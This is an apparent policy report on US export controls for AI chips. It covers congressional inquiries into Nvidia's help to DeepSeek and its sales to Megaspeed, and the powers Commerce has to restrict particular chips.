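The letter's two main technical quotations are weaker evidence than they look, because both appear word for word in DeepSeek's own paper, published in December 2024. The figure of 2.788 million hours is in the abstract. The other quotation, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", follows the word "our" in the paper, where DeepSeek's researchers are describing their own work. Nvidia's staff may simply have been summarizing the paper. Moolenaar presented the co-design phrase as a description of Nvidia's help, and Bloomberg Law quoted part of it in the headline *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

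Nvidia's files may contain better evidence, such as emails about particular pieces of code, but Moolenaar quoted none. His other examples concern DeepSeek's finished models. Nvidia proposed packaging one as a ready-to-run product for business customers and used R1 to help write software for its chips.

V3's design explains nearly all of the difference in training hours between it and Llama. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment it processes. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use and the amount of text. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so Llama needed roughly 11 times as much computation.

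Nvidia's engineers could have helped DeepSeek get its H800s to work together. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's researchers wrote software that avoids most of this delay by sending data while the chips are computing. Without Nvidia's help, DeepSeek might have needed more time or more chips, but the letter doesn't indicate how much more.

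### Whether Nvidia broke a rule

Moolenaar did not name a rule that Nvidia had broken. Nvidia sold the H800 in China before the government restricted it in 2023, and the restriction did not require Chinese buyers to stop using chips they already had. The records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, which carried Reuters' account.

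The EAR can also restrict technical help. For example, an American company needs a license to support a Chinese military intelligence agency, and may not service a chip it knows was exported illegally. But Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that there was no public sign that it was a military contractor. He wrote that Nvidia had treated it as a partner "deserving of standard technical support." Based on the published evidence, Nvidia acted legally. That conclusion could change if Nvidia's files showed that its engineers knew of military customers or worked on smuggled H100s.

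Moolenaar objected to a government policy that restricted chips to hold back Chinese developers but left an American company free to help one of them get more out of the chips it already had.

### From technical help to military benefit

Moolenaar concluded from this history that chip sales to seemingly civilian buyers in China "will inevitably result in a violation" of the H200 rule's limits on military use. Besides the claim about Nvidia's help, his conclusion depends on the claims that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, that the models make it more capable, and that H200 sales would lead to the same result.

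There is fairly good evidence that the military uses the models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation think tank, found dozens of military procurement documents over six months that requested tools based on DeepSeek. That is a small number on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but the study also found pilot projects and an aircraft designer who said his team used the model. The State Department official told Reuters that procurement records mention DeepSeek more than 150 times and that the company had provided services to military research institutions. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the military is "likely" using the models for intelligence work, based on a contractor's claim to have supplied one.

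Much less is known about how useful the models are. Researchers at a Chinese military university praise DeepSeek for running on modest hardware and claim it could help commanders respond faster to electronic attacks. Cheung and Lau report that others in the military warn that R1 is too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Moolenaar's examples include military hospitals and mobilization planning offices. DeepSeek may save these offices time, but that would fall well short of an advantage in combat.

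Nvidia responded that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications." Some evidence supports this. Reuters found that organizations affiliated with the military wanted and used Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and one of the largest DeepSeek contractors builds its systems mainly on Huawei hardware. But Nvidia's response doesn't address part of Moolenaar's concern. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the military can benefit from a model trained on Nvidia chips even if it runs the model on Huawei's. In an earlier statement quoted by IBTimes UK, Nvidia called military use of restricted chips a "nonstarter without support, software, or maintenance." If support matters that much, the committee had good reason to ask who received it from Nvidia.

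Moolenaar's conclusion about the H200 does not follow as he put it. The H200 rule bars buyers from passing the chips to the military or letting it use them over a network. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. If a Chinese company trained a model on H200s and published it, the military could run it on Huawei chips without anyone violating the rule. Even perfect screening of buyers would not keep the model from the military, which is a serious problem for a policy that relies on screening. This is a stronger reason to limit the chips that any Chinese developer can buy than to improve certificates. Moolenaar seemed to accept this when he called for rigorous enforcement even if it ended H200 exports to China.

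### Effects on policy

The House Select Committee on China has claimed some influence over the decision to restrict the H20, but its published report cannot have prompted that decision because the ban came first. In *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (July 2025), the committee wrote that the April ban "closely followed" its report. When the committee published the report, Nvidia had already announced that the ban would cost it up to $5.5 billion, as Claims Journal noted. The committee may have pressed Commerce privately before then.

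The July press release also says the report found the H20 "instrumental" to R1. The report makes no such finding, though it estimates how many H20s DeepSeek had and recommends restricting them. DeepSeek's papers list the H800 as the training chip. H20s are good at serving models to users and may well have helped DeepSeek do that with R1.

By then the administration was preparing to let H20 sales resume. Moolenaar objected and proposed an export limit that would change as the best chips made in China improved. In the January 2026 letter, he asked Commerce for clearer guidance on military users and a briefing by February 13. BIS has kept its case-by-case policy for the H200.

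The BIS rule of November 2026 is closer to what the committee wanted. The April 2025 report recommended controls on remote access and closer scrutiny of exports to places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore. The rule does both, though its remote-access controls are narrower than the committee's proposal, which covered all data centers with American chips. How much the committee influenced the rule is unclear, since it came 19 months after the report and the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Moolenaar was still calling for legislation in November 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026).

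Neither inquiry established how DeepSeek got any H100s it had. DeepSeek's purchase records are in China, where Congress cannot in practice enforce a subpoena, and Nvidia's sales records may not show where a chip went after the first buyer resold it. In a December 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) described DeepSeek as "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia" chips. To prove that, investigators would have to trace the chips through the companies that bought and moved them.

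## The Megaspeed inquiry of November and December 2026

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud computing company with facilities in Malaysia. It became an Nvidia customer in 2023 and reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips after June 2024. American investigators suspect that some of those chips went to China. In November 2026, press reports about Megaspeed, one of its former executives, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang set off the largest congressional inquiry into chip sales so far.

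No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and prosecutors have announced no charges against it. Much of the public account comes from unnamed officials or from witnesses who have their own conduct to defend.

### The case against Megaspeed

The most reliable account of the government's investigation is a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on November 17. The departments said they don't usually comment on open cases but were making an exception to correct inaccurate reports. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave the company's account under oath on December 2. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists the main passages by page. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and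 its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects unnamed officials' claims to the press, which are the source of other details.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia accepts Megaspeed as a customer | Teter's testimony |
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | Joint statement |
| Late 2024 | Commerce checks on chips already shipped to Megaspeed | Teter's testimony |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
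| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| June or October 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list | Joint statement (June), Teter's testimony (October) |
| August 2025 | Teter emails BIS officials about the case | Unnamed official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work on the case | Unnamed sources |

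The Justice Department took the lead at some point after the June inspection. The departments did not say how many chips they think Megaspeed diverted, or what the chips were worth.

If Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June, it did so within weeks of the government's request for records, but if it acted in October, Megaspeed remained an acceptable customer for about four months after federal agents had inspected it. Teter was "certain" of October but unsure about anything earlier, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis of the 183-page transcript. He also testified that Nvidia did not tell the government about the block, so officials presumably got their date from another source. Nvidia's internal records should show when the block began.

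Megaspeed denies breaking any law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). It says Alice Huang left on August 30, 2025 and has no role there now.

### The reported link to Chinese intelligence

Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. By his account it began in late 2024 and ended in late 2025 or early 2026. During that period, Commerce was investigating her company and Nvidia was deciding whether to keep selling to it. That would be a conflict of interest for any chief executive, whoever else she worked for.

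The more serious claim is that she worked for China's Ministry of State Security. The New York Times reported on November 8 that officials had circulated a highly classified memo before President Trump's trip to China in May 2026. People briefed on the memo said it warned that Nvidia's chief executive was close to a Chinese spy. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, reportedly oversaw the drafting and briefed Trump on the subject during the journey. Trump denied hearing about it then. The administration has not released the memo, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conclusion came from direct evidence or from her associations.

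China denies the allegation. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had not investigated her for espionage. It had looked into possibly inaccurate declarations, found insufficient evidence of an offense and given her a stern warning, according to Sharpe Research. Reuters could not reach her for comment. The House chairmen wrote only of a "potential" Chinese intelligence asset, and the public evidence does not support a stronger claim.

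The committees also asked whether she could have seen Nvidia's secrets. On the night of Huang's interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) stated that she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer in China at least once. When the committee released the transcript three days later, it wrote only that she "could have had access." Huang had taken his own devices on the trip. Teter testified that Nvidia trains employees to use loaner devices in certain countries.

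### Whether Nvidia interfered with the Commerce inquiry

Press reports in early November suggested that Commerce had halted its investigation after Nvidia intervened. According to the unnamed official, Teter emailed BIS officials in August 2025 and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The official said the staff declined to meet Teter and forwarded the emails, and that within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book." Commerce did pause its work later that year, but other sources said it did so at the Justice Department's request.

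This is weaker evidence of interference than the headlines implied. Regulators commonly step back when prosecutors take over, to avoid damaging the criminal case. The order of events also fits the departments' claim that the transfer resulted from the June inspection. Nobody has produced a document in which Kessler or anyone else told investigators to stop.

Teter's testimony confirms that Nvidia sought information about the case. He first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when a senior colleague told him about a meeting where Jensen Huang, another Nvidia executive and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed the Singapore government's investigation of her. Teter understood that senior executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Kessler about Megaspeed after the Singapore police had questioned Alice Huang, and he told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations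 with BIS.

Information from the bureau investigating Megaspeed reached Megaspeed's lawyer through its chip supplier. How much harm that did depends on what Kessler and his staff told Teter. If they only confirmed an inquiry that Megaspeed already knew about, it probably did little harm. Any hint about the evidence or the next step could have helped Megaspeed prepare. The communications that two House Democrats requested from Commerce would be better evidence of what was said than anyone's memory of a phone call.

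Commerce has also faced criticism for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List. The Financial Times and other outlets reported that the department had delayed a listing (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had reportedly pushed for one, said on November 13 that "Commerce has the pen." Three days later Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Megaspeed was still not on the list in mid-November, more than a year after the inspection. Prosecutors sometimes prefer to delay a public listing so that suspects do not destroy evidence, but Megaspeed had already known about the investigation for over a year.

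Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and complained that it received "limited information or assistance." This is awkward for the US government, which depends on Singapore's police to inspect companies there.

### From the first letter to the hearing

Brian Mast, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, who chair the House Foreign Affairs, China and Intelligence committees, wrote to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on November 4. They gave him until November 11 to reply and proposed a closed briefing on November 18, according to EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026). By November 10, Republicans were considering a subpoena, according to ABC News' *House Republicans consider issuing subpoena to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

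Huang resigned on November 11, in part over the relationship. The next day the three chairmen wrote to him again, and to Teter and Kessler. They had not yet questioned any of the witnesses, but in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), they already called the affair a "prime example" of why Congress should add four chip bills to the annual defense bill.

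The Senate joined in on November 13, when Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, asked Huang and Lutnick to testify in public, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). The threat of a subpoena was enough to get Huang and Teter to agree to House interviews by November 17, an agreement announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, so he testified as chief executive.

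Huang answered House members' questions on December 1 and senators' questions on December 3, with Teter's interview in between. Scott demanded at the hearing that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, according to Hendrix. The House chairmen released Huang's transcript on December 4 and Teter's on December 7.

Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Banking Committee (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), so the committee should not need the subpoena it authorized. The Justice Department has meanwhile subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in criminal smuggling cases.

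### What Huang admitted and what he could not recall

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Under oath on December 1, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it occurred. When House members asked several times whether he stood by his earlier statement, he pointed instead to Nvidia's compliance procedures. Two days later he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026).

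The admission was overdue, since by mid-November the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six separate chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. One pleaded guilty in October, while the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Huang therefore told Congress little about smuggling that it didn't already know, but Nvidia can no longer easily oppose new controls by denying that smuggling happens.

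Neither witness admitted that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips for diversion. When asked whether he knew of Megaspeed diverting chips to China, Teter replied, "I don't think I know that even today," according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). He added that nobody had raised a concern about diversion. Unless he meant only his colleagues, that is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. Nvidia knew that Commerce was checking shipments to Megaspeed in late 2024, and Commerce asked for its sales records the following May.

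Huang's memory became a story of its own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know." Over a 12-hour session, that is about one every three minutes. He could not say:

- how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much revenue they brought in;
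- whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries;
- how Nvidia had checked Megaspeed or Alice Huang;
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

The count alone proves little, because the chief executive of a company Nvidia's size might not know a customer's subsidiaries, and a careful lawyer would tell him not to guess under oath. But Huang had 27 days between the first letter and the interview to ask his staff for the sales figures. It is also surprising that he did not know why Nvidia had cut off a multibillion-dollar customer whose former chief executive he knew so well. The committee also says in its list that he routinely deletes his messages, which may leave investigators fewer ways to check his account.

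Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness," as CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reported. The phrase has some legal significance because, under the EAR, an exporter "knows" about a diversion if it is aware of a high probability of one, and investigators can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. To make such a case, investigators would need to identify a particular sale and show what warning signs Nvidia had at the time, which the chairmen have not done.

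### The dispute over the sales block

The two witnesses' accounts conflict most sharply on the decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Teter testified that he made the decision himself after Nvidia employees visited a site in Malaysia and were told they could not open the crates. He said he informed Huang "right away" and Huang accepted it.

Huang had said the day before that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact," according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). He first told the House committees that nobody had brought the block to his attention, then clarified that he had learned of it at some point but could not say when. At the Senate hearing, he said he had heard about the block from Teter and had learned the reason for it since his House interview.

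Sharpe Research points out that the remaining conflict is narrower than it first appears. Both men say that Teter told Huang about the block, but they differ on when Huang found out and whether he knew the reason. Teter called the reason "pretty clear" but never said outright that he had explained it, and he twice invoked legal privilege. He also acknowledged that he sometimes wrongly thinks Huang knows something. An honest failure of memory is possible, since the conversation took place more than a year earlier.

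If Teter's account is right, Huang accepted the block without resistance while he was, or had recently been, in a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. He therefore did not protect the customer when his lawyer wanted to drop it, which is an important point in his favor. It does not explain why Nvidia had asked the government about the Singapore investigation a few months earlier.

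### Nvidia's compliance system

Huang repeatedly named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance. According to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mast said that Huang had described Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops." Teter described compliance as a companywide effort. The trade compliance team reported to him, but he did not consider himself its head. When Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, suggested that no single person had been in charge, Teter said, "I think that's right."

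Teter defended the company's checks on Megaspeed, which found no red flags in 2023. He compared Nvidia's chips to laptops and Toyota trucks, whose makers also cannot say where their products end up. He also gave some evidence that the system could stop a suspicious sale, saying that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed and had blocked several prospective deals involving Super Micro after looking into who would get the servers.

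The comparison with trucks is not very convincing. Buying AI chips on Megaspeed's scale takes several billion dollars and a data center. Relatively few customers place such large orders, so Nvidia could examine each of them far more closely than Toyota could examine its truck buyers. But Teter was right that the chips have no built-in tracking mechanism and that a seller has limited control over them after delivery.

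Moolenaar saw a pattern of disregard for national security. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he complained that Teter could not answer questions about "the Alice Huang smuggling ring," as though investigators had already proved that one existed. Overall, though, lawmakers described Teter's closed-door interview fairly. Sharpe Research compared 32 of their statements with the transcript and judged 12 confirmed and 14 partly right or right in substance. Three were not in the transcript, three could not be checked, and the transcript contradicted none outright.

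Nvidia announced new compliance measures in November 2026, after the sales to Megaspeed, so they are not evidence of how carefully Nvidia screened the company. Teter's testimony suggests that the measures would need to give someone clear responsibility for compliance. They would also need to ensure that Nvidia tells the server makers it supplies when it blocks a customer, which it does not do automatically.

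On December 4 Nvidia disclosed that it could not file its quarterly report on time, its first missed deadline since 2006, while a board investigation continued. It described weaknesses in its financial reporting controls and wrote that senior management had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top." That finding concerns accounting controls, but it makes Huang's confidence in Nvidia's other procedures harder to accept.

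### Where the rules fell short

Nobody in the inquiry disputes which chips the rules cover. Changing the TPP thresholds more often would not have kept chips from Megaspeed, because the weaknesses were in the rules on destinations and ownership and in what happened after delivery.

Before the November rule, the headquarters requirement was the main reason a sale to Singapore or Malaysia would need a license, so whether BIS reviewed a sale in advance depended on how the seller understood the buyer's ownership. Teter testified that neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue had raised concerns when Nvidia took it on. A new company with no revenue can have wealthy backers, but the seller had to establish who they were.

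The November rule closes much of this gap, since BIS would now see an order like Megaspeed's before the chips shipped. But the rule came long after BIS opened its investigation in 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing much sooner, but BIS gave up on enforcing it the same month its investigators asked Nvidia for the Megaspeed records. This delay is the strongest argument from the inquiry for frequent updates, and it applies to the list of countries rather than the limits on chip speed.

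If the sales had required a license, BIS might still have approved them based on the same ownership documents that satisfied Nvidia, but it could have set conditions, such as a right to inspect the chips. In Malaysia, Nvidia's employees could not get the crates opened, and their only recourse was to stop future sales.

The block had less effect than it might have because Nvidia did not report it to the government, and Megaspeed could have tried to buy from server makers that had not heard about it. Teter confirmed that Nvidia can see who its server makers' customers are, and accepted that it should not supply a server maker if it knows the chips will go to a cloud company that diverts them. A duty to report blocked customers to BIS would burden exporters very little and would let BIS warn other sellers. The duty might also discourage companies from blocking customers on mere suspicion, so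 the rule would need to protect those that report in good faith.

The interviews also revealed that Kessler had shared BIS's draft security conditions for legal H200 exports with Teter, who worried that Chinese customers might object to them. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the two men also shared drafts with "Chinese military companies," which proposed changes and asked for two more server makers to be included. The chairmen said that Nvidia had helped companies including Alibaba to negotiate.

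Consulting buyers has a practical purpose, since conditions that no buyer will accept amount to a ban. But the conditions are supposed to keep the chips from military users, and the buyers they restrict had a chance to weaken them in private. Congress can ask Lutnick on December 17 whether BIS accepted any of the buyers' changes.

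## Restricting a particular chip with the powers Commerce already has

The Commerce Department can usually stop, limit or attach conditions to sales of a particular chip without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) give it seven main ways to do so, which the table lists roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are typical ones rather than legal limits, and the White House can speed up or hold back any of these actions.

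| Instrument | Legal source | Who must agree | Time to take effect | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | End-use sections of EAR part 744, such as 744.23 | A senior BIS official | Same day | Companies that receive it |
| License review policy | EAR 742.6 for AI chips | BIS, plus White House review if the rule is significant | Weeks | Everyone who applies |
| License conditions | EAR part 750 | Departments that review the application | When BIS issues or changes the license | The license holder and other named parties |
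| Entity List addition | EAR 744.11 | Majority of an interagency committee | Weeks to more than a year | Anyone supplying the listed organization |
| End-use rule | EAR part 744 | BIS, in consultation with other departments | Months | Anyone who knows of the restricted use |
| Technical control line | Control list in EAR part 774 | BIS, in consultation with other departments | Months | Every exporter of chips above the line |
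| Foreign direct product rule | EAR 734.9 | BIS, in consultation with other departments | Months or longer | Companies abroad that rely on US technology |

### Letters, review policies and conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company that it now needs a license for a named product, use or customer. BIS can send one if it sees an unacceptable risk that the goods will go to a use the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already restrict, such as a supercomputer in China. It can also give notice by phone and confirm it in writing within two working days. The chip does not have to meet the thresholds in 3A090, so a letter works well against a product that a company has designed to fall just below them.

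The main weakness is that a letter binds only the companies that receive it. A competitor can keep selling a similar chip until it gets a letter too. BIS does not publish the letters, so the public often learns of one from the recipient's securities filings. BIS can also withdraw a letter without announcing it.

Changing the license review policy affects how BIS judges applications, but not which chips need a license. For a chip that already needs one, a presumption of denial comes close to a ban. BIS could restore that presumption for the H200 by deleting a sentence from section 742.6. Removing the presumption took 38 days, from President Trump's announcement on December 8, 2025, to the rule of January 15, 2026.

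The written policy of case-by-case review leaves BIS a lot of discretion. BIS could refuse every application, or an official who favors sales could speed up approvals. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. To learn how strict BIS is, a committee should therefore ask for its licensing decisions as well as read its rules.

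BIS can approve a sale but attach conditions to the license, such as a cap on the number of chips, a list of permitted users or access to the site for inspectors. It can also revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice, which would stop any chips that have not shipped but could not bring back chips already shipped.

These conditions are hard to enforce in China because American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer. In a November 2026 Senate Finance Committee letter, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal cited press reports that Commerce had approved sales to front companies "with no physical presence at their listed addresses." If BIS missed that before approving the sales, it is unlikely to notice later that a buyer has lent its chips to someone else.

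### Restricting buyers, uses and performance

The Entity List restricts a buyer instead of a chip. The committee that controls it has members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the committee can add an organization by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The other departments could in principle outvote Commerce, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so a reluctant Commerce secretary can easily delay them.

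Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed hours after Nvidia restores CEO* (2026). BIS agents had inspected the company 17 months earlier. American companies now need a license to sell technology to Megaspeed, Bonifacic reported in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (2026). Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers.

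A listed company can often get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule in November, during a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The unanimity requirement makes it hard to remove a company from the list, but BIS needed only a short notice, without public comment, to suspend a rule that would have made the list much more effective.

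Political reluctance can also keep the list from growing. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies since October, the longest gap in more than a decade (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters).

An end-use rule restricts what a buyer does with a chip. Section 744.23, for example, requires a license for many chips if the exporter knows they are going into a supercomputer in China. In a July letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Chairman John Moolenaar estimated that about 4,550 of Nvidia's H20 chips would together reach 200 quadrillion operations per second, the speed that counts as a supercomputer. He argued that the Chinese company Tencent had almost certainly used that much computing power to train a model. But a buyer does not have to tell Nvidia how it will connect its chips, and if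 Nvidia does not know, it may not need a license. The definition of a supercomputer also includes a maximum physical volume, so a buyer could try to avoid it by spreading the machines out.

The November 2026 rule on remote access makes such evasion harder. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts linked data centers together and covers changes in use after the chips arrive, even if the current owner was not part of the original sale. Exporters also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. However, the rule still depends on what exporters know about the data center's customers.

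The November rule also lets the commerce secretary quickly restrict more destinations by adding countries to the five with new license requirements. The secretary must first consult either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio holds both posts, so consulting him would meet the requirement.

A new technical limit applies to every seller and does not depend on anyone's knowledge of the buyer. It takes longer to write because BIS has to find measurements that cover the intended chip without restricting thousands of harmless ones. Chip designers can then build a product just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20.

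### Chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China would never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made chips if they are the direct product of certain US software or technology, or if they come from a factory that depends on equipment made with that software or technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment or software, so the rule covers most of the world's AI chips.

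BIS widened the rule for advanced chips in January 2025 to cover shipments to any country, according to Faegre Drinker, a law firm. The change was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS kept the change when it repealed most of that rule in November 2026. Officials who want to restrict an Nvidia or AMD chip therefore already have authority over shipments from Taiwan and can use one of the faster instruments. They would need a new foreign direct product rule mainly for products or buyers that the existing ones don't cover.

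Such rules are slow to write because they restrict what foreign companies may sell to other foreign companies, and allied governments often object. BIS cannot search a foreign factory on its own authority, but it can threaten consequences. The November rule's summary lists several for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and stricter export licensing. A manufacturer could escape the rule by replacing its American tools and software, but that would take years and might make its chips worse.

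### Public comment and court review

BIS can skip public notice and comment because section 1762(a) of ECRA exempts it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption also covers the Act's provisions on court review, which would otherwise let companies ask a judge to strike down a rule as arbitrary.

Without the exemption, BIS might spend six months considering comments on a proposed ban, which would give Chinese buyers time to stock up. But if BIS skips comments beforehand, it may learn about mistakes only after a rule is in force. BIS is taking comments on the November rule after the fact, until January 19, 2027.

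Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, describes two kinds of lawsuit that remain possible. Plaintiffs could claim that BIS has plainly violated a specific and mandatory prohibition in the statute, or that it has violated the Constitution. The plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not point to a specific prohibition.

ECRA leaves the judgment of whether a chip is harmful to the executive branch, so a company is unlikely to win by arguing that its chip is harmless. Opponents of a sale have the same problem. In December 2025, Rep. Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that licensing H200s would be "deeply at odds with the policy that Congress articulated in ECRA," according to Meeks's office. They may be right, but a judge would probably not enforce a general statement of policy. ECRA's ban on license fees is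 much more specific, so the payments that Trump wanted for the H20 and the H200 are easier to challenge than his decisions to allow the sales.

### The H20, restricted by letter

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the thresholds in 3A090, but gave it enough memory bandwidth to run trained AI models well. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there or with a parent company there, according to a securities filing (Nvidia 2025). The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two, so Nvidia could not avoid it by selling the same chip under another name.

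The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

The next day Nvidia announced that it expected a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell 6% (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). Nvidia had made or ordered large numbers of H20s for Chinese customers and had few other buyers for them. The charge was eventually $4.5 billion, less than expected because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. Commerce said its restrictions also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

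The administration imposed the restriction quickly and reversed it just as easily. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government would let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of negotiations with China over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). BIS could keep the license requirement and approve the applications, so it did not have to repeal anything.

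Congress had trouble following the reversal because there was no published rule. On July 18 Moolenaar had to ask Lutnick whether BIS would presume denial or review the applications case by case. He also asked how many H20s it expected to approve, who would get them and what had changed since April.

In August Trump added terms under which Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD would pay the same share for the MI308. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses themselves did not mention the payment. Commerce was still working out the legal details in mid-August, according to a second article in Fortune (2025).

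American permission did not guarantee sales, either. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track H20s or turn them off remotely. A year later, Chinese officials limited sales of the H200 as well.

### The H200, permitted with conditions

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% payment. BIS carried out the export part of the decision with its January 2026 rule, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under two technical ceilings. Kessler defended the change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an argument that supporters of tighter controls often make too.

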